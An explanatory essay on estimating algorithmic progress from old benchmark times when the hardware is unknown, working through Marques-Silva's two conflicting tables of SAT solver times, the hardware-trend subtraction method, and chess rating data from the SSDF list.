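# What historical benchmark times can show about algorithmic progress when the hardware is unknown and the best algorithms differ

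## What a recorded solving time depends on

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods that programs use, rather than in the machines that run them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines it as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. To measure it over decades, researchers often use old benchmark times, which are lists of how many seconds each year's leading programs needed for a standard problem. Computers improved over the same years, so a fall in solving time reflects both better programs and better hardware, and many of the old lists do not name the computer.

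Katja Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which MIRI announced, gathered records from areas as different as chess and the factoring of large numbers. It included two tables of solving times for Boolean satisfiability, a problem in logic, from the computer scientist João Marques-Silva. Grace reported that the hardware for these tables was unclear.

### Solvers, instances and timeouts

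Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. Each variable in the formula is either true or false. The usual form is a series of clauses, where a clause offers alternatives joined by "or", and the whole formula is true only if every clause is. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)

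If b is false, the clause "a or b" requires a to be true, while "not a or b" requires a to be false, so b must be true. Then "not b or c" requires c to be true, and a can have either value, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, "not b or not c", makes it unsatisfiable, because c would have to be both true and false.

Three variables allow eight combinations of values, which a person can check by hand. A hundred variables allow about 10^30, and formulas from industry can have many thousands of variables, so a program that tried every combination would not finish in any practical time. A solver is a program that settles the question with less work. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes the main change in how solvers do this. The dominant method of the early 1990s guessed a value, worked out what followed from it, and went back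 when a clause failed, much as in the argument about b above. In the late 1990s, a new family of solvers added clause learning. After a failed guess, these solvers record the reason in a new clause so that they don't fail for the same reason again. Clause learning is algorithmic progress in the sense just defined because it reduces the work on any machine.

An instance is one specific formula given to a solver. SAT suits historical comparison better than most problems because its instances still use a standard file format from 1993 and the field has held regular competitions. Grace reports that the 2007 competition alone produced 78,507 times, each for one solver on one instance, all on the same hardware.

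Some instances would take a solver days, so testers set a timeout, a time limit for each run. Fichte and colleagues used 900 seconds, which they give as the default for SAT competitions. When a run times out, the record gives only a lower bound on the solving time. If the entry for one year is "more than 900" and the entry for a later year is 9 seconds, the speed-up is more than a hundredfold and could be much larger. Grace counted timeouts as infinitely long when she took medians of competition results, but left them out when she averaged rates of progress. Competitions also limit memory, so a solver can fail on an instance by running out of it.

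### From operations to seconds

A solver's running time is the number of operations it performs multiplied by the average number of seconds per operation:

$$t = N \times s$$

Suppose a solver performs 10 billion operations on an instance and the machine takes 10 nanoseconds for each. The run lasts 100 seconds. The number of operations depends on the instance and the solver, while the time per operation depends mainly on the machine.

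Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the separate influences easier to follow. They also suit the data, since the best times in the competitions that Grace studied spread over about six orders of magnitude. In logarithms, a recorded time is a sum of five terms:

$$\log t = \text{instance difficulty} + \text{solver} + \text{machine} + \text{interaction} + \text{run error}$$

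A larger term means a longer time. The instance difficulty term is higher for a formula that is slow for solvers in general. The solver term is lower for a solver that needs fewer operations, and the machine term is lower for a computer that runs operations faster. The last term, run error, covers variation in time when the same solver runs on the same instance and machine, due to causes such as random choices inside the solver or other programs using the processor at the same time.

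The machine-solver interaction is the extent to which the gain from a new machine depends on which solver runs on it. It arises because the seconds per operation are an average, and solvers differ in the mix of operations they perform. Fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of times as long as adding two numbers the processor already holds. A new computer with much faster arithmetic but only slightly faster memory will therefore greatly speed up a solver that spends most of its time on arithmetic, but hardly speed up one that spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory.

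Even with five terms, this is a simplification, because one solver can be faster than another on one family of formulas and slower on a different family. Grace found that between consecutive competitions, the best time barely changed on some instances, fell to a small fraction of its earlier value on others, and rose to two to ten times its earlier value on a few. The solver term is therefore safest to interpret for a single instance or a family of similar instances.

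### One equation, two unknowns

Take the 100-second run again, and suppose that a list compiled some years later gives 5 seconds for the same instance. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes the instance difficulty, which has not changed. If one also ignores interaction and run error, which is generous, two unknowns remain: the machine factor (how many times faster the later computer is) and the algorithmic factor (how many times faster the later solver is on the same computer). The two records supply a single equation:

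$$\text{machine factor} \times \text{algorithmic factor} = \frac{100}{5} = 20$$

Any pair of numbers with a product of 20 fits.

| Machine factor | Algorithmic factor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | The computer improved and the solver did not |
| 10 | 2 | Mostly the computer |
| 4 | 5 | About equal shares |
| 1 | 20 | The solver improved and the computer did not |
| 40 | 0.5 | The later solver is worse, and a much faster computer hides it |

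The two times are consistent with the bottom row, although it looks strange. For example, a list might include a later program that its developers wrote for a different kind of formula.

Adding more instances does not separate the solver's contribution to the speedup from the machine's. If the two lists share ten instances instead of one, each instance gives another estimate of the product of the two contributions, and averaging them only reduces the effect of run error. Adding more years does not help either if each year has a new solver and a new machine, because each year adds one equation and two unknowns.

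Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different values of the unknowns fit the data equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts AI systems and the tests for them on one scale, has a milder version of the problem. In its model, a system's score on a test depends on the difference between the system's capability and the test's difficulty, so adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty does not change the fit. The paper sets the difficulty of one test to zero to fix the constant. This is enough because the constant does not affect the gap between two systems, and because the paper includes only systems with results on more than three tests, which gives it plenty of overlap. Old solving times usually lack that overlap, so one can shift any amount from a year's solver term to the same year's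 machine term without changing the fit, but this changes the estimated gap between the old solver and the new one.

One crossed measurement, such as running the old solver on the new computer, would be enough to separate the machine factor from the algorithmic factor. If that run took 25 seconds, the machine factor would be 100/25 = 4 and the algorithmic factor would be 25/5 = 5.

With interaction in the picture, even this answer is incomplete. If the machine factor were 4 for every solver, the new solver would take 20 seconds on the old computer. Suppose it actually takes 40. The new computer is then 8 times faster for the new solver and 4 times faster for the old one, and the new solver beats the old one by a factor of 5 on the new computer but only 2.5 on the old. Both figures are correct, and "the" algorithmic factor does not exist until someone says which machine they mean. Real solvers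 do differ in this way: when Fichte and colleagues moved from a 1999 computer to a 2019 one, the solver Grasp went from 73 solved instances to 76, and the solver siege from 37 to 93. (Something similar holds for language models, where *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured algorithmic gain depends on the scale of computing at which one measures it.)

### What counts as hardware

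The machine term has many components besides clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. In 2007 and 2009, for example, the organisers of the SAT competitions used the same 3.00 GHz Intel Xeon processors, with 2 GB of memory and a 2 MB cache (a small, fast store on the processor for data in frequent use). In 2011 they switched to Xeon cores at 2.67 GHz, with 32 GB of memory and an 8 MB cache. The 2011 machine's clock was 11% slower, but Grace thought the machine might be somewhat faster overall because it was newer and had more cache and memory.

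On industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best time fell on average to 75% of its former value between 2007 and 2009, when the hardware stayed the same, and to 41% between 2009 and 2011, when it changed. If solvers had improved equally in both intervals, the 2011 machine would have to be roughly 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor (0.75 divided by 0.41). Grace thought the new hardware was probably not enough to explain the difference. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and she had the specifications of both machines, which nobody has for most old records.

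Memory matters especially in SAT solving, because a solver that learns clauses has to store them and consult them constantly. For their modern computer, Fichte and colleagues chose a processor with much larger caches, which they say usually benefit SAT solving, over a more recent design. For their old computer, they went back no further than a Pentium III from 1999, because modern operating systems and solvers need at least 1 GB of memory and they could not find an older suitable machine with that much.

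Extra processor cores, which can each run a program independently, help only solvers that can divide up their work. The effect of word size (32-bit or 64-bit) is less predictable. In Grace's chess data, ratings rose by an average of 120 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength in chess, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association upgraded its test machines in 2008. The upgrade doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and replaced a 32-bit operating system with a 64-bit one. Using other comparisons, Grace attributed around 30 points to the move to 64 bits and somewhere between 0 and 30 to the doubled processor speed, so most of the gain apparently came from the extra cores. Moving to 64 bits did not reliably help old SAT solvers. When Fichte and colleagues compiled them for 64 bits, the solvers often solved fewer instances than the 32-bit versions,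 or crashed.

Part of the machine term is software. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, and a better compiler can produce faster instructions from the same source. Programs in languages such as Java also depend on a runtime, the program that executes them, and its version affects the solving time too. Whether to count such gains as hardware or algorithmic progress is partly a matter of convention, but the choice changes the estimate of algorithmic progress. Fichte and colleagues installed a 2019 operating system and a modern compiler on their 1999 computer, so only the hardware was old. A time recorded in 1999 would also reflect the compiler and operating system of 1999.

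Two recorded times can also differ because they measure different kinds of time. Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, runs from the start of the program to its end. Processor time is the time processors spend working on the program, summed over all cores. A solver that keeps four cores busy for 30 seconds has an elapsed time of 30 seconds and a processor time of 120 seconds. A solver that runs on one core for 30 seconds, but spends 20 of them waiting for a disk, has the same elapsed time and a processor time of 10 seconds. Times labelled only "seconds" in an old table could be either kind. The SAT competition figures in Grace's survey are processor times summed over processors, while Fichte and colleagues recorded elapsed time and loaded instances into memory beforehand where a network file system might have caused delays.

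All of this applies to modern computers too. In *Reliable Benchmarking*, Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026) list differences in hardware architecture and running several tests in parallel among the things that make solvers hard to benchmark.

### Four ways to treat old timings

Most discussions of the long-run pace of hardware start from Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit would double every year, and he later lengthened the interval to two years. The prediction covers only component counts, so estimating seconds per operation from it requires further assumptions.

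Researchers have four main ways to get an algorithmic factor from recorded times. They can subtract an estimate of the general hardware trend from the total speed-up, assuming that the record-setters used the best machines of their day. They can run a standard calibration program on both computers, or look up its published times, and rescale the solving times by the ratio. They can run any surviving old solvers alongside new ones on a single machine, which makes the machine term the same for all of them. Or they can count the operations each solver performs instead of measuring seconds, in an attempt to measure $N$ directly.

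## Two tables of SAT solving times that disagree

Marques-Silva's satisfiability times are a good test of these methods because his two tables list different times for the same instance and year. The "year table" has a column for each year, and the "solver table" has a column for each solver.

### The year table and the solver table

The year table is the older of the two. Grace describes it as a collection of historical times that Marques-Silva reported, and says the hardware is unclear. She cites no publication for the table. The times are in seconds, and ">3000" marks a run that reached the timeout.

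| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6288 | >3000 | >3000 | >3000 | >3000 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | >3000 | >3000 | >3000 | 2.9 |
| aim200-2_0-no-1 | >3000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| dubois100 | >3000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| pret150_25 | >3000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| bf1355-638 | 1805.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| ssa2670-136 | 40.66 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The solver table comes from a later comparison by Marques-Silva of solvers from different periods on nine instances. Grace took it from page 59 of Marques-Silva's slides for "Boolean Satisfiability Solving: Past, Present & Future", a talk at a Microsoft Research workshop in Cambridge in July 2010. The timeout in this table is 1,800 seconds.

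| Instance | Posit '94 | Grasp '96 | Chaff '03 | Minisat '03 | Picosat '08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6288 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 |
| 9pipe_9_ooo | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 |
| w08_15 | >1800 | >1800 | >1800 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
| fifo8_300 | >1800 | >1800 | 348.5 | 53.66 | 39.31 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | >1800 | >1800 | 17.47 | 110.97 | 44.95 |
| design_1 | >1800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
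| design_3 | >1800 | 3.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grace says it is unclear whether the hardware used for the solver table was historical or contemporary. If all five solvers ran on one recent computer, the table is a fixed-hardware re-run, and dividing one column by another gives an algorithmic factor directly. If each solver ran on a computer of its own period, that factor also includes up to fourteen years of hardware improvement.

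Two clues in the tables suggest that at least some of the "historical" times come from later runs. Each table has a single timeout for all its columns, whereas times copied from papers of different years would probably have come with different limits. The stronger clue is the instance 2dlx__bug005, which has entries in the year table under 1994, 1996 and 1998, although its name matches a series of formulas from microprocessor verification that appeared only around 2000. If the match is right, somebody ran the older solvers on this formula years after their release. These clues don't identify the computer, and the other rows could have a different origin.

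Competition organisers of the period did report their hardware. SAT Competition's *SAT2002 competition news* (2002) describes a cluster of 30 dual-processor Pentium III computers at 450 MHz, each with 1 GB of memory. It also corrects an earlier announcement that they were Pentium IIs, so published hardware details can be wrong.

The years in the solver table's headings are uncertain too. Biere, who helped to build a collection of old solvers called the SAT Museum, lists Posit under 1995, Grasp under 1997 and Chaff under 2001. A heading could refer to the year of a paper, or to the year of the version that Marques-Silva ran. This affects any rate of progress per year. On design_1, Chaff is 99 times as fast as Grasp. Spread over the seven years between the solver table's labels, that is a 1.9-fold speed-up per year, but over the four years between the museum's labels it is 3.2-fold. (Neither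 rate is Grace's; both follow from the listed times.)

### Four ratios

Three instances appear in both tables. One of them, c6288, times out in every column of both, so it can't show whether the tables agree.

The other two instances, ssa2670-136 and bf1355-638, are formulas from the testing of circuits for faults. Both have times for 1994 and 1996 in each table. Grace notes that these times differ but does not calculate by how much. Dividing each time in the year table by its counterpart in the solver table gives four ratios:

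| Instance | Year | Year table | Solver table | Ratio | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 1994 | 40.66 | 13.57 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ssa2670-136 | 1996 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 5.5 | 5.1 to 5.8 |
| bf1355-638 | 1994 | 1805.21 | 310.93 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| bf1355-638 | 1996 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 4.2 to 7.7 |

The last column allows for an error of half a unit in the last printed digit of each time. This hardly affects the 1994 times, which have at least four digits. But Grasp's printed time of 0.02 seconds on bf1355-638 could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 seconds, so the ratio of 5.5 in that row is less precise than it looks.

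All four times are longer in the year table, by a factor of three to six. Grace says the differences "should give some idea of the variation in measurement" and suggests they may come from using different leading algorithms for those years. Different computers are the other obvious possible cause.

The year table's 1994 entry for bf1355-638 is 1,805.21 seconds, five seconds over the solver table's timeout. If Posit had taken that long in the solver table, it would have timed out, and there would be no ratio for this instance.

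### Could the computers explain the difference?

If both tables used the same solver for any given year, the instance and the solver cancel out, and each ratio reflects only the difference in speed between the two machines.

In the simplest case, one computer produced the whole year table and a faster one produced the whole solver table. All four ratios should then be equal. Three are nearly equal and are consistent with the second computer being about 5.5 times as fast. The fourth, the 1994 ratio for ssa2670-136, is only 3.0, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

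Suppose instead that the year table used a computer from each year while the solver table used one later computer. The 1994 computer would be slower than the 1996 one, so the ratios should shrink between those years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a common rule of thumb, the ratios should halve. For bf1355-638, the ratio should fall from 5.8 to 2.9, so the solver table should list 0.04 seconds for 1996, but it lists 0.02. Rounding allows for a drop to 4.2, but not to 2.9. For ssa2670-136, the ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.5.

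A bigger problem for this explanation is that the ratios are too small. The solver table includes a solver from 2008, so if all its times come from one computer, they were measured in 2008 or later. By the rule of thumb that computer speed doubles every two years, a 2008 computer would be 128 times as fast as one from 1994, but the 1994 ratios are only 3.0 and 5.8. If the year table used a 1994 computer and the solver table a 2008 one, the year table's 1994 solver would have to be about 43 times as fast as Posit on one instance and 22 times as fast on the other. Even if the rule of thumb is off by a factor of several, it seems much more likely that either the year table's 1994 times come from a later computer, as the clue from 2dlx__bug005 also suggests, or the solver table's Posit times come from an old one.

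A third possibility is that the testers for both tables used computers of the period. The ratio for a year would then depend on which two computers they had, and an expensive workstation could have been five times as fast as a modest desktop computer of the same year.

These versions differ on which computers were involved, but each implies that the two instances should have the same ratio within a single year, because the same solver ran on the same pair of computers. The 1996 ratios are equal within rounding error, but the 1994 ratios differ by a factor of 1.9. A machine factor that changes from year to year therefore fits the 1994 times no better than a constant one does.

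The machine-solver interaction does not explain the disagreement, since by assumption the solver is the same for both instances. The machine factor would have to depend on the formula as well. This can happen if, for example, one formula fits in the newer computer's cache and the other does not, so the newer computer speeds up the first more. Nobody can check this without knowing which computers were used.

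Chaff allows one more comparison, which Grace does not make. Malik's *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* dates Chaff to 2001, as the SAT Museum does, so Chaff may be the solver behind the year table's 2001 column. If so, its times are 0.02 and 0.01 seconds in the year table and 0.02 and 0.02 in the solver table, giving ratios of about 1 and 0.5. A constant machine factor of 5.5 would have cut Chaff's time on ssa2670-136 from 0.02 to under 0.004 seconds, which would appear as 0.00 in the solver table. The ratio instead shrinks between 1996 and 2001, which on the face of it suggests that the year table's times come from computers of the period.

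This comparison deserves little weight, though, because runs of one or two hundredths of a second may consist mostly of starting the program and reading the formula. Picosat '08 was slower than Grasp '96 on bf1355-638, taking 0.03 seconds to Grasp's 0.02, but it was about 50 times as fast on the harder design_1. The solver table may also use a later version of Chaff than the one from 2001.

### Could the solvers explain it?

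The year table does not list its solvers, and the leading solver of a year is often open to dispute. Malik's timeline places Grasp, SATO and Stålmarck's method all in 1996, and any of them could stand for that year. The choice for 1998 is no easier, since Zhang's course slides list RelSAT, which Bayardo and Schrag published in 1997, as another solver that learned from its failed guesses. So Grace's suggestion is historically plausible.

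A difference in solvers between the two tables is less plausible for 1996 than for 1994. Zhang's slides credit Grasp, which represents 1996 in the solver table, to a 1996 paper by Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, so the compiler of both tables co-wrote it. He could have used someone else's solver for 1996 in the year table, but his own would be the natural choice. The ratios are consistent with that, since the two for 1996 agree within rounding. For 1994, when he had no solver of his own in the solver table, the ratios for the two instances differ.

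The solver table also shows that two solvers labelled with the same year can differ greatly in speed. Chaff '03 is 6.4 times as fast as Minisat '03 on 4pipe_4_ooo, but Minisat is 6.5 times as fast as Chaff on fifo8_300. On w08_15, Minisat finished in 99.1 seconds and Chaff reached the timeout, so Minisat is at least 18 times as fast there. On design_3, the two take about the same time. These comparisons assume that both solvers ran on the same computer. Ratios between the times of different solvers therefore tend to fall on both sides of 1, and they can be far apart.

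The four overlap ratios look different. All are above 1, and the largest is less than twice the smallest. Differences between the solvers alone could produce this pattern, but they would have to be in the same direction each time and of similar size. With so few ratios this could be chance, but a general difference in machine speed, plus something smaller that affects ssa2670-136 in 1994, seems the better explanation.

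That smaller effect could well come from a different solver. If the machine factor is 5.5, Posit would have needed about 75 seconds for ssa2670-136 on the year table's computer. The table lists 40.66 seconds, so the solver used for that entry would have been about 1.8 times as fast as Posit. On bf1355-638, Posit would have needed about 1,710 seconds, which is close enough to the listed 1,805 that Posit could have produced that entry. This would fit a year table that lists the best time of the year for each instance, with Posit the fastest on bf1355-638 and another solver the fastest on ssa2670-136.

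I would not lean on that reconstruction: it fits the numbers because it came after them.

Grace's suggestion could fit any four ratios, because it lets us choose a machine factor and any solver for each entry, so the ratios cannot refute it. They do rule out the simplest explanation, that the same solvers ran on two computers that differed by one constant factor, unless a run went unusually well or badly. They also make it unlikely that one table came from a 1994 computer and the other from a 2008 computer. But we cannot tell from the ratios whether the tables differ because of a different solver, a different version of Posit, different settings, a lucky random choice or a copying mistake. Finding out which solver and computer produced even one of the 1994 entries would settle more than further arithmetic.

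### What happens when the tables are combined

For many purposes the disagreement would not matter if researchers only compared times within the same table. When one computer produced a whole table, its speed affects every entry equally and cancels out of any speed-up within that table, but not out of a speed-up that takes the earlier time from one table and the later time from the other. The following speed-ups from 1994 to 1996 are again calculated from the listed times and do not appear in Grace's survey.

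| Source of the 1994 time | Source of the 1996 time | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year table | Year table | 34-fold | 16,400-fold |
| Solver table | Solver table | 62-fold | 15,500-fold |
| Solver table | Year table | 11-fold | 2,800-fold |
| Year table | Solver table | 185-fold | 90,000-fold |

When each estimate uses times from only one table, the two estimates for bf1355-638 are within 6% of each other, which is closer than the rounding of 0.02 would lead us to expect. Estimates that mix the tables are 32 times apart. For ssa2670-136, the estimates are about 1.8 times apart using single tables and 16 times apart when the tables are mixed. Mixing sources distorts the estimates most when the two tables differ by a similar factor in both years, because that difference cancels when both times come from the same table.

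Grace combined the tables in a chart that draws one line per instance from 1994 to 2008. Where both tables have a time for the same instance and year, she used the lower one. For ssa2670-136, this takes the 1994 and 1996 times from the solver table. The solver table has no column for 1998, so the time for that year has to come from the year table:

| ssa2670-136 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
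| Year table alone | 40.66 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Lower of the two tables | 13.57 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In the combined series, the solving time rises about fourfold, from 0.22 seconds in 1996 to 0.95 in 1998, but in the year table alone it falls by about a fifth over those two years. For bf1355-638, the time doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds in the combined series but falls from 0.11 to 0.04 in the year table alone. The increases in the combined series are not evidence that solvers got worse.

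If both tables were meant to record the best time anyone could achieve in a given year, and one missed the best solver, the lower time is closer to the true best. But if the times differ because of hardware, taking the lower one means using the faster computer's times for years that both tables cover and the slower computer's times for years that only its table covers. Dividing the year table's 1998 time by 5.5 would give 0.17 seconds and remove the apparent slowdown, but the tables don't overlap in 1998, so this assumes that the factor of 5.5 applies to that year.

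Very short times cause a separate problem in the chart. Its vertical axis is logarithmic and cannot show zero, so Grace entered 0.001 seconds for times listed as zero. Minisat's 0.00 on ssa2670-136 therefore appears as 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 that Picosat took five years later. But a time just under 0.005 rounds to 0.00 and one just over it rounds to 0.01, so the two solvers may have been almost equally fast.

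An error of a factor of four doesn't change the broad picture, since it is small beside a fall from 40 seconds to a few hundredths of a second. It matters more for whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, which is one of the questions Grace asked, because a switch between sources can add a jump to a smooth series or hide a real one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has reposted some of the survey's figures and refers readers to the paper for their descriptions. Someone who sees the combined chart without its description can't tell that part of a line's shape comes from a change of table.

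### The choice of instances

According to Grace, Marques-Silva chose the instances in the year table to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had progressed, especially solvers for practical and industrial problems. He did not choose them to be representative, so the table would be a poor guide to the average rate of progress even if we knew the hardware.

Between 1994 and 2001, the time to solve ssa2670-136 fell about 2,000-fold, or 66% per year, and the time to solve bf1355-638 fell about 180,000-fold, or 82% per year. These rates are much higher than those in Grace's summary of the SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, where the improvement was 5 to 15% per year, depending on the type of problem. The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because the year table covers an earlier period that includes the arrival of clause learning, and its times may include better hardware. Even so, Grace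 associates the faster progress with surveys that use problems "chosen after the fact".

She generally advises trusting competitions over retrospective analyses, and problems singled out early over problems chosen after the progress had happened. This is because anyone who looks back for good examples will find the formulas on which solvers improved most.

Selection may also affect when progress appears to happen. Grace observes that the largest speed-ups in these data tend to come early, often as a jump from a timeout to a modest solving time. Three instances in the year table make such a jump between 1994 and 1996. One of them, aim200-2_0-no-1, goes from more than 3,000 seconds to 0.01, a speed-up of at least 300,000-fold. After that, the table can show almost no further improvement on it, because it lists nothing finer than a hundredth of a second. If an early breakthrough makes an instance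 trivial, that instance will show a large early gain and nothing afterwards, however much solvers improve on harder formulas. On ssa2670-136, which still had some room to improve, the speed-up was 48-fold from 1998 to 2001, compared with 34-fold from 1994 to 1996.

Marques-Silva did include failures. No solver in either table finishes c6288, and none in the solver table finishes 9pipe_9_ooo. But calculating a speed-up requires two finished runs, or at least one, so these instances drop out of any average of speed-ups, which raises the average. Grace thinks an optimistic sample is still useful for showing the high end of progress, as long as people read it that way.

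## The case for subtracting the hardware trend

We may never identify the computers behind Marques-Silva's tables, but Grace argues that knowing roughly how fast hardware improved is often enough to estimate algorithmic progress, because "we can often assume state-of-the-art hardware is being used". One can then subtract hardware's approximate share from the total progress. For solving times, this means dividing the total speed-up by the speed-up that the hardware trend predicts.

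### A lower bound on the solver's share

Suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months, an assumption more generous to hardware than the two-year doubling used above to compare the tables. Over the two years from 1994 to 1996 it gives a machine factor of

$$2^{24/18} \approx 2.5$$

In the year table, the time for ssa2670-136 fell 34-fold over those two years, which leaves about 13-fold to attribute to the solver after subtracting the hardware trend. The time for bf1355-638 fell about 16,400-fold, which leaves about 6,500-fold. Hardware alone could explain the second fall only if computer speed had doubled fourteen times in two years, or about once every seven weeks.

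These conclusions hold even if we know little about the computers. If all the times in the table came from one computer, the full speed-ups are due to the solvers, and dividing by 2.5 understates their progress. Dividing by 2.5 could also overstate it. If the 1994 run used a four-year-old computer and the 1996 run used a new one, the machines are six years apart, which is four doublings, or a factor of 16 in speed. The solvers would still account for a factor of about 2 on ssa2670-136 and about 1,000 on bf1355-638.

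The method works best for setting a lower bound on the solver's contribution. An analyst who doesn't know the right machine factor can divide the total speedup by one that is certainly too large, and the solver must account for at least the speedup that remains. For bf1355-638, almost any defensible machine factor will work.

The assumption about state-of-the-art hardware is also stronger than necessary. If both record-setters used computers three years behind the best of their day, the delay cancels and the trend still gives the right ratio. Errors arise when one was further behind than the other or used more processors.

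### Small gains and long periods

If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, hardware alone cuts solving times by a factor of about 1.6 per year. When the total speedup is close to that, subtracting the hardware trend gives answers that are useless or plainly wrong.

The SAT competitions provide a check because their hardware is on record. From 2007 to 2009, when the machines stayed the same, the speed-up on industrial and handcrafted instances was about 1.3, all of it from the solvers. Someone who didn't know the hardware would divide this by 2.5 to remove the hardware trend, get 0.53, and conclude that solvers had become about half as fast. From 2009 to 2011 the speed-up was about 2.4, and the same calculation gives 0.97, or no progress, although Grace thought the new machines explained only part of that gain.

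The method also becomes less reliable over longer periods, because an error in the doubling time compounds. Over two years, the choice between an 18-month and a 24-month doubling time hardly matters, since the hardware speedups are 2.5-fold and 2-fold. Over the fourteen years between Posit '94 and Picosat '08, they are about 645-fold and 128-fold. Picosat solved bf1355-638 about 10,000 times as fast as Posit did, so the speedup due to the solver would be 16-fold with an 18-month doubling time and 81-fold with a 24-month one.

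A published comparison of the two kinds of progress has the same weakness. Grace quotes a 2004 report on scientific computing, which says that between 1970 and 1995 faster computers alone would have sped up simulations of model spin systems (simplified models of magnetism) by a factor of a thousand, and that better algorithms added a further factor of ten million. A thousandfold gain in 25 years means one doubling every two and a half years. At 18 months per doubling, hardware would have contributed a factor of about a hundred thousand. If the report's total is right and its hardware figure is wrong, the algorithmic gain falls from ten million to about a hundred thousand. That is still enormous, so the report's broad point stands, but the algorithmic gain would be about equal to the hardware gain instead of ten thousand times larger. Grace also warns that the report seems to have been written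 to win support for such simulations, so its examples probably show unusually fast progress.

Subtracting the hardware trend therefore works best for large gains over short periods, and the early columns of the year table contain several. The subtraction does not correct for how Marques-Silva selected the instances, though, so the 6,500-fold figure is a sound estimate of algorithmic progress on one formula but a poor estimate for SAT solving as a whole.

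### Hardware's share of chess progress

Chess has much longer records than SAT solving, and its usual scale makes the subtraction literal. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. If the stronger player leads by $d$ points, its expected share of the score, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

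A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so a program's rating depends on the other players in its pool. Doubling the speed adds a roughly constant number of points, at least over a limited range, so hardware's contribution can be subtracted from the total gain.

From 1985 to 2007, the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list rose by about 50 points per year. To subtract the hardware trend, one also has to know how many points a doubling of speed is worth, and the estimates that Grace collected differ widely. In their 1991 book on computer chess, David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one move deeper, and that each extra level is worth about 200 points. Six times the speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling would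 be worth about 77 points. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points. Grace's own estimate, based on the SSDF's 2008 upgrade described earlier, was only 0 to 30 points for a doubling of processor speed.

| Source of the estimate | Points per doubling | Points per year from hardware | Share of 50 points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Newborn | 77 | 52 | All of it |
| Forum lore | 60 | 40 | 80% |
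| The 2008 upgrade | 0 to 30 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 40% |

The last two columns again assume a doubling every 18 months. The first row implies that better programs contributed nothing, which Grace rejects as implausible. Ken Thompson's experiments with the chess machine Belle in the 1970s found that each extra level added about 200 points only up to a rating of 2,000, which the best programs reached around 1980, and added less above that. There is also direct evidence that software improved, since on equivalent hardware Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rates a little over 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1.

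Grace summarizes the estimates as very noisy but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress in chess. The table is consistent with that, but also with many other possibilities.

Subtracting an assumed hardware trend gives the wrong answer when the hardware hasn't changed, as the SSDF's own tests show. Its year-end leaders from 2001 to 2007 all ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon processor, while the top rating rose from 2,709 to 2,935, so the 226-point gain came from better programs. The assumed trend would give four doublings in those six years. Subtracting 60 points for each, as the forum lore suggests, would remove 240 points and wrongly imply that chess programs had become slightly worse.

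### The Swedish list in 2008

By 2008 the SSDF's Athlon was old. The association was criticized for its substandard machines and began testing on a four-core Intel Core 2 Quad Q6600 at 2.4 GHz, according to ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*. The first program to lead the list on the new computer was Deep Rybka 3, with a rating of 3,238 in September 2008. That was about 300 points above the leader's rating at the end of 2007. In the preceding years, the top rating had risen by about 38 points per year.

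From the SSDF list alone, it is hard to separate the effect of the new computer from that of the new program. Grace notes that the jump coincides perfectly with both the change of hardware and Deep Rybka 3 overtaking Rybka 2.3.1. A smooth hardware trend doesn't help separate them, because the association had skipped several years of hardware improvement and then caught up in one step.

Other lists can separate the causes. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT) also jumped at around the time Rybka 3 appeared, although neither changed its hardware. Their jumps therefore reflect the program. The SSDF's jump reflects the program and the computer together, so the difference between the jumps is an estimate of the computer's contribution:

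$$\text{SSDF jump} - \text{jump on unchanged hardware} = \text{gain from the new computer}$$

Grace says this difference is about equal to the 120 points that the average SSDF program gained at the upgrade, and concludes that Rybka and the new hardware each produced a large jump.

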